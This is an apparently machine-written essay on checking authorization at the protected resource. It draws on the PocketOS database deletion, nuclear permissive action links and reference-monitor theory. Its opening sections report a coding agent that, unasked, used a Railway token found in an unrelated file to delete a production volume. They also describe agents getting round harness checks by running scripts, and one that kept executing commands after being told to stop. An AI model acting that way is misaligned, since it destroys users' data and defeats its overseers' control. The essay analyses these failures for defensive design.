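# Enforcing authorization at the protected resource instead of trusting the agent that uses it

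## What does it mean to check authority at the resource?

Checking authority at the resource means that the protected database, network or weapon checks each request against its own record of permissions and gives no weight to what the requester says or intends. This is an old approach in access control, the branch of computer security that deals with who may do what to which data, accounts or machines. A hardware example is the permissive action link, a coded device that stops whoever physically holds a nuclear weapon from arming it without the right code.

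The approach has a new use with AI agents, which are AI systems that choose and carry out actions through tools, using authority that a person or organisation has given them. The protected resource is the thing an action affects, such as a database, a file store or a bank account. To act on it, the agent usually presents a credential, which is a secret or signed token sent with the request to show who is asking or what they may do. An agent that can read files and run commands can also come across credentials that nobody meant it to use, as one did in April 2026 at a small company called PocketOS.

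### The deletion of PocketOS's database

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to handle reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the event of Friday 24 April a day later in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. He was using Cursor, a coding tool, with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Cursor was the harness, the program that runs a model as an agent, passes it context and executes its tool calls. PocketOS kept its database with the hosting company Railway on a volume, Railway's term for a block of permanent disk storage.

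The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system where developers test changes before customers see them. It hit a credential mismatch and, though nobody had asked it to delete anything, tried to clear the error by deleting a Railway volume. It needed a token for Railway's API, the interface through which programs send Railway commands, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. Crane had created that token to add and remove custom web domains. The agent then sent a single request containing the command volumeDelete and a volume's identifier. That volume held the production database, the live data on which PocketOS's customers ran their businesses, and Crane says the deletion took nine seconds.

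When Crane asked for an explanation, the agent quoted an instruction never to run "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user explicitly asks. Git is a program for tracking versions of code, and deleting a volume is not a git command, so the rule, read literally, did not cover the deletion. The agent's reply, which Crane calls a confession, is weak evidence of what caused the deletion, because a model asked to explain its own action will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The agent also said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging. Regardless of whether it had, nothing in the request could have shown Railway's server whether the agent was guessing or making an informed decision.

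The server deleted the volume at once. Railway's web dashboard gave users 48 hours to cancel a deletion, but the API applied no such delay. This difference was public knowledge. After another customer lost a volume through the API on 13 April, a Railway employee explained in the help-forum thread *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that the 48-hour window covered only deletions made in the dashboard. Railway's programming guide, *Manage Volumes with the Public API*, also warns that the command permanently deletes the volume and all its data.

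Railway stored a volume's ordinary backups on the volume itself, so Crane at first had only a three-month-old copy to restore. He spent the Saturday helping rental firms rebuild their bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails as customers arrived to collect cars. Railway then recovered the data, and Financial Express reports that Crane later confirmed this. Mahmoud Abdelwahab writes in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company also keeps offsite copies in case of disaster, and that the deletion had made backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Railway announced in *Changelog #0288*, published on 1 May, that volume deletions through the API can now be undone for 48 hours, as in the dashboard.

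### What the token allowed

Crane and Railway disagree about whether the token's access could have been narrower. Crane wrote that Railway's tokens can't be limited by operation, environment or resource, so every token is "effectively root", the account with full control of a computer. Abdelwahab answered that Railway has four levels of access and that this token had the widest, which covers everything in the account. "The right scope existed", he wrote, though he conceded that the page for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious.

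Railway's documentation supports each of them on a different point. Crane was wrong to say that no token was limited by environment, since a January 2026 copy of Railway's *Public API Reference* already described project tokens that work in only one environment of one project. But he was right that tokens were not limited by operation. *Using the CLI*, Railway's 2024 guide to its command-line program, says that a project token allows all project-level actions in its environment. Railway's later *Public API* still sorts tokens by account, workspace and environment, and lists none that allows domain changes but forbids deletions.

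That gap weakens Abdelwahab's answer more than he acknowledges. Crane wanted a token for editing domains. If the domains belonged to live services, as seems likely, the narrowest suitable token was one for the production environment. That token could presumably also have deleted the production volume. Limiting the token to that environment would have protected Crane's other projects, but probably not this database.

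### Holding a token, proving an identity, having permission

Authentication establishes who is asking. Authorization determines whether that requester may perform this operation on this resource. Possession of a credential means only that someone or something has a copy of the secret.

At PocketOS, the agent possessed the token because it could read a file on the machine. Authentication succeeded because the token was genuine and belonged to Crane's account. The token is sent in a part of the request named "Authorization", after the word "Bearer", which is confusing because it only identifies an account there. The server can then check that account's permissions. Those permissions included deleting volumes, so authorization also succeeded according to Railway's records. But Crane had meant to permit domain changes, while Railway's entry for the token allowed everything.

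The server also could not tell Crane from his agent. Abdelwahab writes that the API honoured the request as it would have honoured one from an automated deployment script. A week before the incident, Railway (2026) had advertised that its own command-line agent "can do anything you can do and nothing more", a limit that excludes very little when the user owns the account. Some credentials do not identify a person at all. According to Railway's *Access groups*, a workspace token "authenticates as the workspace itself rather than as a person", and the company advises customers to treat it as equivalent to administrator access.

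In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent to wipe*, Darren Guccione, who runs the security firm Keeper Security, called the deletion an access control failure. His company sells access control, but the diagnosis fits if it includes the people who set the permissions, because the server enforced exactly the grant it had on file. Aaron Rose of Check Point, another security vendor, told ITPro that an agent needs its own account with only the permissions it requires. A server could then treat the agent differently from its owner, unless the agent used the owner's token instead.

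### Four places to put the check

A check on an agent's actions can sit in the model's instructions, in the harness, in a gateway or at the resource. Its location affects who can remove or avoid it and what information it can use.

Instructions, such as the rule about git commands, are text that the model reads before it acts. Anyone who can edit the text can remove the check, and the model can fail to follow it even when the text is unchanged. Because the model has the user's request, it is better placed than any other component to judge whether a deletion serves the task. But it may still be wrong about the world outside the conversation, as it was when it guessed about staging. Testing can't guarantee that the model will follow its instructions. Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, first responded to Crane that such a deletion should be impossible and that "We have evals for this".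 Evals test how an AI system tends to behave. If Cooper meant the ones Abdelwahab describes, they cover Railway's own assistant, but Crane was using Cursor.

Unlike instructions, the harness can refuse to execute a command. It has the exact text of each tool call and often the conversation around it. But it runs on the requester's side, so whoever configures it can switch the check off. An agent may also bypass the check with a command that has the same effect but that the check does not recognise, for instance by putting the request in a script and running that. The harness also lacks facts about the resource. On PocketOS's machine, the target was a string of letters and digits that did not identify the volume as production. Crane quotes Cursor's claim that its "Destructive Guardrails" can stop tool calls that would damage production systems, yet the two safeguards he says failed, Cursor's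 system prompt and his own project rules, were both text instructions. He also cites a failure in the harness itself, a bug that a Cursor employee acknowledged in December 2025, in which an agent kept executing commands after a user had typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING".

Confirmation prompts in ordinary software can also be bypassed. The code for volume commands in Railway's command-line client (version 5.6.1) uses a confirmation prompt and a two-factor check, but a request sent directly to the API runs none of that code. The client's own help text also shows an example of deletion with a "--yes" option.

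A gateway is a separate component on the path between requesters and several resources. It is one form of what security engineers call a policy enforcement point, the component that allows or blocks a request. The gateway's operator can remove the check, but the agent cannot edit it from its own machine. The agent can still bypass the gateway if another route leads to the resource and the resource accepts the agent's credential there. A gateway receives the identity behind the request, the operation and the name of the target, and it may handle traffic to many services. It has the resource's internal state only if someone has arranged to supply it.

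Railway runs a server that is close to a gateway for agents. It uses the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI tools to services. The user signs in through a browser and picks which projects to share, the tokens are short-lived, and the agent gets a fixed set of tools. An agent on the same machine with access to an account token could still send requests directly to the API, as PocketOS's agent did, so Abdelwahab's conclusion that these limits mean an agent cannot "go rogue" is too strong.

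A check at the resource runs in the system that performs the action, here the Railway server that deletes volumes. Only Railway can remove the check, and a requester cannot avoid it as long as every route to the volume passes through it, a condition known as complete mediation. The 48-hour delay failed that condition because it applied to deletions through the dashboard but not through the API. The server is also the only component with first-hand information about the token's limits, the environment the volume belongs to, and whether a running service is using the volume. Crane complained that nothing warned that the volume was in use by a named service, and only Railway could have supplied that warning reliably. However, the server has no information about the purpose of the request, because it has no record of the conversation in which somebody asked for a fix in staging.

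### The principle, and why a narrow token is not enough

A resource's decision to allow or refuse a request must not depend on the requester's honesty, competence or good behaviour. If two requests carry the same credential, name the same operation on the same resource, and arrive when the resource is in the same state, the resource should treat them alike, whether the sender is a careful engineer, a confused model or a thief. If nobody with the power to grant the operation has granted it, the resource should refuse all three. A requester may still supply facts, but the resource should act on them only when it can verify them itself.

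Railway's API met the requirement of equal treatment, since it treated the agent as it would have treated anyone with that token. But the grant had no useful limit. The token permitted everything, so the database's safety depended on the competence of whoever held the token, which the resource had no way to measure.

The delay that Railway added afterwards applies to every requester, including an owner with a good reason to delete a volume. In an August thread, *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026), a customer asked Railway to remove an unwanted volume, and Railway replied automatically that even staff could not shorten the 48-hour window. The delay limits the damage from a bad order but does not determine who may give one.

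Railway customers have asked for read-only access. On the company's forum, mariocodesforfun asked whether the API offered it and learned that tokens should inherit the permissions of the user who holds them, which suggests creating a separate, restricted user for an agent. In August 2026 another customer, dimau, asked for a read-only token in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents*, because an agent might delete production data. The author of the accepted answer said Railway had none, pointed to the Model Context Protocol server, and recommended written instructions telling the agent to ask before doing anything destructive, the kind of check Crane had relied on.

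A narrower token, where one exists, restrains an agent only if the server checks it on every request. The server must look up the token's scope, determine what the request would affect, and refuse if the two do not match. Without that check, a token labelled "staging" will delete production data as readily as any other token. Only Crane knew the scope he intended for his token, so no server could check it. Railway does make this kind of comparison in its sign-in system for outside applications, which offers viewer, member and admin levels. It does not grant an application a higher level than the user's own role.

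The comparison also has to cover the right object. Railway's API distinguishes a volume from a volume instance, which is the volume as it exists in one environment. The agent's command named a volume. Before carrying out such a command from a staging token, a server would have to check whether the volume also had an instance in production. According to the agent's later account, it never checked whether the volume's identifier was shared across environments.

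## How does a permissive action link stop the person holding the weapon?

PocketOS's agent could reach the volume only through Railway's server, because Railway had the disks. The United States had no such advantage with the nuclear weapons it kept in Europe around 1960. Allied guards surrounded the weapons and allied pilots sat in the aircraft that carried them, but American law gave neither group the right to use them. They were custodians, people who physically possess something without the authority to use it. A sentry, a fence or a written rule could restrain a custodian only until he decided to defy it. The permissive action link (PAL) puts the restraint inside the weapon.

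### Bombs on allied runways

In 1958 the US government asked Congress to relax the Atomic Energy Act so that it could share more nuclear equipment and information with its allies. Defense Department officials said that the nuclear components of bombs and warheads would stay apart from the aircraft and missiles. Within two years, allied aircraft and missiles stood on alert with complete American weapons attached.

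The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which supervised nuclear matters for Congress, sent a subcommittee under Representative Chet Holifield to inspect the bases in late 1960. The US Department of Defense's *History of the Custody and Deployment of Nuclear Weapons* (1978) quotes the subcommittee's report. The subcommittee had "serious doubt" that the Americans at these bases still possessed the weapons in the sense required by the Act, which forbade any foreign government to possess one. It recommended PALs on every nuclear weapon in NATO Europe. The Defense Department's standard was that nobody should be able to take a weapon without both using force and breaking an international agreement.

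In the best-known story from the tour, whose details are hazy, a lone American sentry of about eighteen stood with a carbine beside an armed allied aircraft. Someone asked what he would do if the pilot suddenly decided to take off, and he said he would shoot the pilot. Harold Agnew, a physicist from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, told him to shoot the bomb.

Little had changed by April 1962, when a State Department observer toured the bases and wrote *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962). At a German air base, an American with a pistol stood by each alert aircraft, and a German guard with a machine pistol stood almost next to him. The American could use his weapon only to defend his own life or if the German air force asked him to. A circle painted around each aircraft marked an area that nobody was to enter alone. The rule's designers had assumed two Americans would watch each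 other, but in practice a German guard watched the American.

At the Jupiter medium-range missile sites, American control depended on an officer in a van who held one of the keys needed for launch. The Pentagon was considering replacing the key with a combination lock. The observer thought this would only delay a determined user, who could get the officer out of the way, eventually reach the electrical connection behind the lock and launch the missile. The Americans kept much tighter control of the main storage area, but it rarely contained Jupiter warheads and had no means of launching them. The observer concluded that allied forces "could easily help themselves" to the weapons on alert.

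Nuclear units had orders not to fire, or even make final preparations, without specific authority from the American commander in Europe, but orders restrain only people who obey them. *The U.S. Nuclear Presence*, a National Security Archive commentary reprinted by OpEdNews, reports that General Earle Partridge's task force considered the safeguards adequate for weapons under American control. The task force still recommended steps to prevent the seizure of weapons assigned to allied forces.

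### Kennedy's order

Engineers at Los Alamos and at Sandia, the laboratory responsible for most of a weapon's non-nuclear parts, had already designed a coded switch to go inside the warhead. Agnew took an early version to a closed hearing of the Joint Committee. Two people would connect a control box to the weapon by cable and enter a four-digit code, each knowing only two of the digits. A small mechanism inside the weapon then took between thirty seconds and two and a half minutes to unlock it.

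President Kennedy ordered the devices on 6 June 1962 in National Security Action Memorandum 160, *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO*. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had given him five options. The cheapest covered the Jupiter warheads in Turkey and Italy and the bombs on allied alert aircraft, and would have cost $2.9 million. Kennedy chose the broadest, which covered all weapons sent to NATO commands for American or allied use, including those in Britain and those for naval attack aircraft on carriers in European waters. Wiesner estimated that it would cost $23.4 million and be complete by August 1964.

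The easiest goal for the locks was to stop a single deranged person, and Wiesner thought existing safeguards already did this in part. He expected the new locks to do it much better, and also to deter American or allied troops from using a weapon without permission during a crisis or battle. His review did not cover whether the locks would satisfy the law on American control. The hardest goal was to make a weapon useless to an army that had seized it. Wiesner told Kennedy that the available equipment could not fully do this, because the weapon would have to destroy itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. The PALs of 1962 therefore offered real protection against a custodian who had to act quickly, but much less against one who had time and a workshop.

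### The switch in the arming path

The basic design is no longer secret. In a typical bomb of the period, capacitors discharged into detonators around a shell of explosive, which crushed the nuclear material at the centre. Arming the bomb meant charging the capacitors from its batteries through circuits that raised the voltage, and the detonators could not fire without that charge.

In a declassified 1961 memo, Agnew proposed to break the sequence at the arming stage. A coded receiver would sit deep inside the weapon, with a cable running to a socket near an access door. Its output switch would keep the critical arming circuits open. To unlock the weapon, an operator would plug a controller into the socket and send the code. The right code would close the switch and allow the normal arming sequence to begin. Unlocking a weapon therefore does not fire it. In the early models, according to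 *Cold War Nuclear Weapons Safety* (2014), a small electric motor drove a combination lock, which engaged the arming switch.

Designers could have interrupted the wires to the detonators instead, but one bomb of the time, the Mark 5, had 92 detonation points and would have needed 92 switches. Someone could also have charged the bomb without the code, which is dangerous in itself. In *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, Steven Bellovin (2004) draws a rule for computer security from this kind of design: "find the One True Mandatory Path — and block it." Bellovin, a computer scientist who has never held a security clearance, pieced together his account from public and declassified documents.

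Some weapons could not easily take the new switch. As a stopgap, Wiesner's plan put a mechanical combination lock over the socket for an arming plug, which was required to arm the weapon. A thief who forced the lock would still have needed the plug, which the plan kept in a safe that would destroy its contents.

Later PALs came in lettered categories.

| Device | Code length | Weapons and features |
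|---|---|---|
| Mechanical lock | 3 digits at first, later 5 | Nuclear land mines, some artillery shells, Honest John and Nike Hercules missiles |
| Category A | 4 digits | Pershing missile; the crew plugs in a portable controller |
| Category B | 4 digits | Aircraft bombs; a controller in the cockpit can send the code, and later models limit wrong tries |
| Category C | 6 digits | Locks after too many wrong tries; many accounts leave this category out |
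| Category D | 6 digits | Lance missile, some bombs and artillery shells; accepts several unlock codes, plus codes for training and for disabling the weapon |
| Category F | 12 digits | Disables the weapon after repeated wrong codes |

A declassified Department of Energy description is the source for the weapons listed here, the five-digit locks, and the code lengths for categories A, B and D. The rest comes from books and articles by people who studied the devices or helped build them.

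### Guessing the code or cutting around it

A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values. The prototype took at least thirty seconds to unlock. If each wrong guess took that long, someone working without a break could try every code in about three and a half days. A member of the two-person team knew half the code and could try the remaining 100 possibilities in about fifty minutes.

Longer codes make guessing harder, and a limit on wrong tries helps even more. The number of tries that a modern PAL permits is not public. If it were ten, a thief guessing at random would have roughly a 6 in 100,000 chance of unlocking a Category D PAL, which accepts any of six codes out of a million possible values. But a legitimate crew could also enter the wrong digits under stress, and Bellovin writes that too many wrong codes will permanently disable a modern weapon, which then has to go back to the factory.

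Someone with tools might try to bypass the code by rewiring the weapon. Engineers attached the earliest PALs to circuits that a skilled person could wire around fairly easily, so they placed later ones deeper in the weapon and gave some of them false markings. From 1961, designers at the Livermore weapons laboratory assumed that a captor might reach the lock and looked for a way to ruin the weapon if he tampered with it. By 1964 they had shown that this could work, and PAL categories D and F use the approach. In these designs, a protective skin surrounds the PAL or the whole weapon, and piercing it damages parts that the weapon needs to detonate.

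The barrier reportedly also responds to X-rays, which could otherwise show an attacker where to cut. American officials worried about secret X-raying before the barrier existed. In 1962, specialists at the German base were monitoring the weapons convoys and searching vital areas every month for signs of it, and had found none.

How the newest PALs work inside the barrier is still classified, and Bellovin labels his ideas about it as hypotheses. One is that the code operates several switches on the high-voltage path. He thinks older models may have used rotors like those in Second World War cipher machines, and newer ones a microprocessor. Another is that the weapon stores its firing program or timing data in encrypted form and the code supplies the key. An attacker who got through the barrier could bypass a switch by connecting the wires on either side of it, but would still need the key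 to decrypt the data. Encryption would therefore be more secure, but Bellovin found no published evidence that any weapon uses it this way. He reports that the category F device appears to be impossible to bypass, though outsiders cannot test that judgment.

### A lock on the warhead and a lock on the launcher

Bellovin (2004), in *The secret code is 00000000*, reserves the term "PAL" for a lock built into the weapon, inside its tamper barrier, although people often use it for any coded lock in a nuclear system. A use-control system regulates the missile or aircraft that delivers the weapon. In normal operation, either one stops a crew without the code from carrying out a nuclear strike, but only a PAL still locks the warhead after someone separates it from its launcher.

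Suppose thieves remove a warhead from a missile that has only a use-control system. They can't launch the missile, but they no longer need it. The warhead's safety devices still block detonation until they receive a signal of human intent and detect the physical conditions of a missile flight: strong acceleration, free fall, then deceleration and heat. These inputs come from outside the tamper barrier, so Bellovin thinks the thieves could presumably fake them. If the warhead has a PAL, the lock stays with it, so removing the warhead from the missile doesn't bypass the lock.

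A PAL alone does not stop a rogue crew from launching the missile without the code. The warhead would arrive unable to produce a nuclear explosion, but the target country would see the missile coming and might respond before finding that out.

The two locks can also cover different stages of one mission. When B-1 bombers were on alert, ground crews unlocked the PALs before takeoff. After that, the PALs no longer restrained anyone, but a separate coded switch on the aircraft kept the crew from releasing the weapons until an authorization code arrived.

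### Accidents are a separate problem

Fire, lightning or a crash can send stray current through a weapon even when nobody is trying to use it. In 1961 a B-52 broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina, and the accident triggered all but one of the safety mechanisms in one of its two bombs.

Modern American weapons guard against this by enclosing the critical electrical parts in an insulated region. The power that arms the weapon can enter only through two devices called strong links, which block it until they receive a particular signal. One responds to a deliberate input from the operator and the other to the motions of a normal flight. Engineers put the chance that an accident defeats a single strong link at less than one in a thousand. If the two fail independently, the chance that both fail is below one in a million, which is the official requirement. Designers also include weak links, such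 as a capacitor that melts at a fairly low temperature, so that a fire disables the weapon before it can defeat the strong links.

The operator's signal is a pattern of 24 bits that an accident is extremely unlikely to produce, and one wrong bit locks the device. Bellovin calls it a safety system rather than a security system because the pattern is not secret. It should stop lightning, but it won't stop a thief who has looked up the pattern. A PAL code stops the thief because it is secret, but that secrecy doesn't affect whether a fire could close the switch.

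A secret code is little help against an accidental launch caused by a fault in the launcher, because nobody has given an order. Bruce Blair (2015), a former launch officer for Minuteman, the Air Force's long-range, silo-based missile, quotes a 1962 manual about an alarm that meant roughly half the conditions for launch had been met. Calibrating the missile would prevent an accidental launch for about two hours and forty minutes. After that, Blair writes, the Air Force could only park a truck on the silo lid and hope that the truck would fall in and crush the missile.

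### What a correct code proves

A PAL closes its switch when the correct digits are entered, regardless of who enters them or why. It cannot check whether the president gave the order, whether the order is lawful, or whether it rests on a false radar warning.

The rest of the system does not automatically supply that judgment either. Blair (2020) writes in *Loose Cannons* that the American command system "was designed to speedily enable, not block" a president's use of nuclear weapons. The Pentagon's war room prepares a launch order that contains the authentication and unlock codes, and sends it directly to the submarines, bombers and missile crews that will carry it out. The locks therefore open as readily for a disastrous presidential order as for a justified one. Stopping a disastrous order requires either a person in the chain of command to refuse it or the country to change the rules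 about who may give one.

The president carries a different set of codes, on a small card, that identify him to the people who transmit the order. President Carter's card once went to the dry cleaner's, and the FBI accidentally took President Reagan's after he was shot. Neither loss gave anyone a PAL code. In terms of the distinction from Railway's API, the card is for authentication, while the PAL code is like the token that Crane's agent found, because it works for anyone who enters it. The lock's protection therefore depends on who has the code, and Bellovin notes that air bases hold PAL codes in encrypted form.

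### The case for leaving the locks off

Nuclear planners call their basic requirement "always/never". A weapon must always work when the proper authority orders its use and must never work otherwise. A lock helps prevent unauthorized use, but it also adds a way for the weapon to fail when its use is authorized.

The American military opposed PALs for this reason. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. They thought that readiness mattered more and that the weapons in Europe were safe enough given what the forces there had to do. General Lauris Norstad, who commanded NATO's forces, agreed.

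Their position was stronger than it may look today. Alert aircraft and Jupiter missiles had to be ready to go within fifteen minutes, and a Soviet attack would probably have begun with the headquarters and radio links that supplied the codes. Those links were inadequate even in peacetime. According to *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program*, the radio system meant to give the American commander direct contact with his units was unfinished in April 1962, and there seemed to be some confusion at headquarters about the messages that would release the weapons. A crew that received a garbled order could still try to work out what it meant, but a garbled code would leave them unable to use the weapon.

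An enemy who knew this would also have a reason to attack the code holders first. If destroying a few command posts would leave thousands of warheads locked, the locks could encourage the attack that the warheads were meant to deter. Giving the codes to more people would reduce this risk, but it would also increase the chance that someone misuses or loses them.

Unlock codes were hardest to deliver to submarines. Extremely low frequency radio reaches a submarine deep under water, but Bellovin gives its speed as one bit a minute. A twelve-digit code contains about 40 bits, so it would take about 40 minutes to send, not counting the order itself. Other radio bands are faster but require the submarine to come nearer the surface or put up an antenna. The danger a PAL guards against was also smaller on a submarine at sea, which has no foreign custodians aboard and is hard to capture. The US Navy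 long relied on procedures that required much of the crew to cooperate, though by 1997 it had added a use-control system to its submarine missiles.

Britain relied on its officers' discipline even for weapons on land. The BBC programme *Newsnight* reported in 2007 that the Royal Air Force's nuclear bombs had no coded lock before their withdrawal in 1998, and that crews armed them with a key like one for a bicycle lock. The government's chief scientific adviser, Solly Zuckerman, had recommended PALs in 1966. The Royal Navy answered that it would be "invidious" to suggest that its officers might defy clear orders. British missile submarines can still fire without a code from shore, though one officer can't do it alone. The argument for this is strongest if an attack has destroyed London, because nobody may be left to send a code. But discipline depends on who holds the weapon, so it offers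 no protection if the wrong people get hold of it, which was the American worry in Germany and Turkey.

The American resistance was also partly political. According to Bellovin (2025), in *When your security is too secure*, senior generals considered Kennedy too young, inexperienced and liberal, and they took his order as a sign that he distrusted them. That may explain why the dispute was so heated, but it doesn't answer the objection about codes arriving late.

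Wiesner tried to answer this concern, telling Kennedy that the equipment was simple enough not to make the weapons less reliable. A unit that could receive an order to fire could receive a four-digit code with it, and no one could control the weapons without some such order. If necessary, headquarters could also release the codes in advance to the American officer at each site, which would restore the readiness that existed before the locks.

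Releasing the codes early would also restore the old lack of control, as Wiesner acknowledged. Headquarters would be most tempted to do so in a severe crisis, when a frightened local commander is also most likely to act without permission. Still, the lock means that units are not always able to use their weapons. Someone at a higher level has to decide to give them that ability, and can decide differently for different units.

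According to Bellovin, PALs eventually won the generals over by improving readiness. Weapons that the Soviets couldn't use if they captured them could be stationed much closer to the front. At least for battlefield weapons, this is a good reply to the Joint Chiefs' claim that no single device could improve both safety and readiness. But installation was slow. Some American weapons in Greece or Turkey still had no PAL in 1974, and in 1981 about half the PALs in use were mechanical combination locks.

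### Eight zeros

Kennedy's 1962 order did not cover the Minuteman missiles in the United States. The US Department of Defense memo *Permissive link for Minuteman* (August 1963) put off a decision about them until a feasibility report was ready. A coded control was later added to Minuteman's underground launch centres. A missile would then respond to the launch keys only after the crew had "enabled" it with an eight-digit code.

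Blair says that until 1977 this code was 00000000 and that every crew knew it. He witnessed part of that period directly, as he served in the Air Force from 1972 to 1974. According to the National Park Service, he was responsible for ten missiles, with forty more as backup. In a 2014 document for Congress, the Air Force denied that anyone had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman.

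Blair replied by citing the Air Force's own manuals. According to the 1973 edition, the code switches will be set at 00000000 "under normal conditions". A crew might still have changed the setting before a launch, but the launch checklist had no step for entering a code. A crew member was to turn the enable switch, which sent whatever code the panel was showing. The March 1978 manual has a new step for inserting an unlock code.

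The best evidence comes from Strategic Air Command, which ran the missile force. Its official history for 1977 describes a programme to end the launch centres' "independent launch capability" by removing the enable code from them and sending it with the order to fire instead. This confirms the most important part of Blair's claim, that crews already had what they needed to enable their missiles. The history doesn't give the code, so the evidence for the zeros is the 1973 manual and the memory of Blair and, he says, thousands of other crew members. The Air Force's denial could be literally true if it meant that nobody had ever enabled missiles for a real attack, but it is unconvincing as an answer to Blair.

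Popular versions of the story claim more than this evidence supports. Damn Interesting's *I've Got the Same Combination on My Luggage* says that the code was set to zero for seventeen years, until 1977, and that Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, had overseen the installation of the locks but didn't know about the code setting. That would mean the code was set in 1960, two years before the first Minuteman went on duty and three years before the Pentagon postponed its decision about locks for the missile.

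Bellovin objected in 2004 that Blair's original account treated the Minuteman code as a PAL code. The zeros were on a use-control system that governed the launch of the missile. They would not have unlocked a PAL in a warhead, and they are not evidence of whether the PALs in Europe worked. Bellovin added that PALs were meant for weapons that someone might capture and had nothing to do with American launch officers.

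Bellovin wrote in 2025 that the Minuteman control was meant to stop the officers in the launch centres from firing on their own. The older safeguard was a pair of keys, several metres apart, that two people had to turn at almost the same moment. From what he had read, launch officers had worked out that one person could turn both with a spoon and a piece of string. If so, the code was the only technical obstacle to a lone officer in a launch centre, and printing it in the manual removed that obstacle. The hardware still worked, since turning the keys would have had no effect until the missile received the code.

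Bellovin credits the change to Blair, who took his concerns to Congress. Blair himself attributes it to Strategic Air Command's plan to save money by using fewer crews, and the command's official history supports him. The plan let one officer sleep during a shift, which meant relaxing the rule that two people must watch each other, so the command needed a technical safeguard to compensate. Today, according to the US Air Force's *The myth of the big red button*, the codes for enabling and launching a Minuteman come from the National Security Agency and US Strategic Command.

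## What must be true of a software check that cannot be bypassed?

A PAL has only one path to block, but data on a shared computer may be reachable in dozens of ways. Some of the people looking for those ways have valid accounts and can write their own programs.

In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances, and some with none, to use the same machines at the same time. It commissioned a panel to plan the necessary research, and *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out the panel's conclusions. Existing defences mostly kept outsiders away from the computer, but the panel worried more about a malicious user who already had legitimate access, roughly the position of an allied crew with an American bomb. The panel proposed checking every reference that a running program makes to data, devices or other programs.

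### Subjects, objects and a table of permissions

In Anderson's terms, a subject is anything that can request access, such as a user or a program, and an object is anything a subject can access, such as a file, a printer or an area of memory. A program can also be an object, for instance when another program can stop it. The access rule is a table with a row for each subject and a column for each object, and each cell lists the permitted operations, such as read, write or execute.

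A reference monitor compares every attempted access with this table. The permissions come from an outside authority, so a program cannot gain one by asking for it. Anderson required the mechanism that makes the comparison to be always invoked, tamperproof, and small enough to analyse and test completely.

### A file service with two routes

Suppose a company keeps its files on one service. Staff normally open them through a web page, and a restore tool copies files back from backup after an accident. Ben, who works in the warehouse, has no permission to read the payroll file.

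If the check is tamperproof and simple but not always invoked, Ben can bypass it. For example, the restore tool's programmers may have left the check out because they expected only administrators to run the tool. Ben can then use the tool to restore the payroll file into his own folder, and the check never receives the request. Anderson held that a program exempt from the check becomes part of the security mechanism, and must itself be tamperproof and small enough to analyse. Railway's API had a similar gap when it lacked the dashboard's delay on deletions.

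Now suppose both routes use the check and its code is short and correct, but the check isn't tamperproof. The service stores the table of permissions in a file that Ben can edit. He adds "read" beside his name and asks for the payroll file through the web page. The check applies the table correctly and allows the request.

Finally, suppose both routes use the check and Ben can't alter it, but it has grown too large to analyse. The code that interprets file names contains a mistake. When Ben asks for a file in the calendar folder and adds characters meaning "go up one level, then into payroll", the check approves a calendar request, but the service opens the payroll file. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, explain that such mistakes go unnoticed because normal use doesn't include attempts to exploit them. Finding them takes line-by-line inspection,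 which is practical only for a small design.

A huge check might contain no mistakes, but its owners would have no way to know. They couldn't find out by attacking it either. Anderson reported that all known "tiger teams", groups that tried to break into systems to test them, had succeeded. If one failed, he argued, the system's security would be unknown.

Saltzer and Schroeder also recommend that a check refuse anything not explicitly permitted. A mistake in a list of permissions tends to lock out someone who should have access, and who then complains, whereas a mistake in a list of prohibitions tends to let someone in and may go unnoticed.

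Anderson found all three faults in a real system, Honeywell's HIS 635 computer with the GCOS III operating system. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs had to call the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off. Even if GCOS III itself counted as the monitor, its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many to analyse. Anderson thought the success of several break-in exercises was enough to show that the system did not resist tampering. He made similar criticisms of every other commercial system.

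The US government's catalogue of security controls still lists Anderson's three properties almost word for word. But CSF Tools' *AC-25* shows that none of its standard sets of controls for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems includes the reference monitor.

### Complete mediation and the trusted computing base

Saltzer and Schroeder turned the "always invoked" requirement into a general principle, complete mediation: "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The principle applies during startup, recovery from failure, shutdown and maintenance, so it covers the restore tool. It also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. Saltzer and Schroeder were sceptical of systems that save time by remembering earlier decisions. If an administrator withdraws Ben's permission, such a system must update every remembered copy of the old decision.

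Complete mediation therefore depends on more than the code that reads the table. Rushby (1984), in *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, explains this with an office where clerks handle classified folders. Clerks with different clearances work in separate offices, the folders are in vaults, and a guard in the hallway decides which vault each clerk may enter. The guard may do his job perfectly, but if a door connects two offices, a clerk with no clearance can walk through and read secret papers. Rushby concluded that only correctness is a property of the guard, because whether clerks can avoid him or interfere with him depends on the building.

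The trusted computing base is all the mechanisms on which a system's security depends. They are called "trusted" because their failure could break security, even if nobody has good reason to be confident in them. In the file service, the base includes the checking code, the table, the tools for editing the table, and the parts of the operating system that keep Ben's programs away from them. It also includes the restore tool if that tool can read the disk directly.

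Even a perfect reference monitor relies on assumptions. Anderson's version assumes that the hardware works and that other mechanisms have correctly identified the user, protected the machine and its storage from physical interference, and secured the communications between them.

### Where the comparison with a weapon lock fails

A PAL has versions of all three properties. It is always invoked because it sits in the arming path, the tamper barrier protects it, and the early mechanism was simple enough for a small team to examine. Its permission table would have only one object, one operation and no named subjects, since anyone with the code passes.

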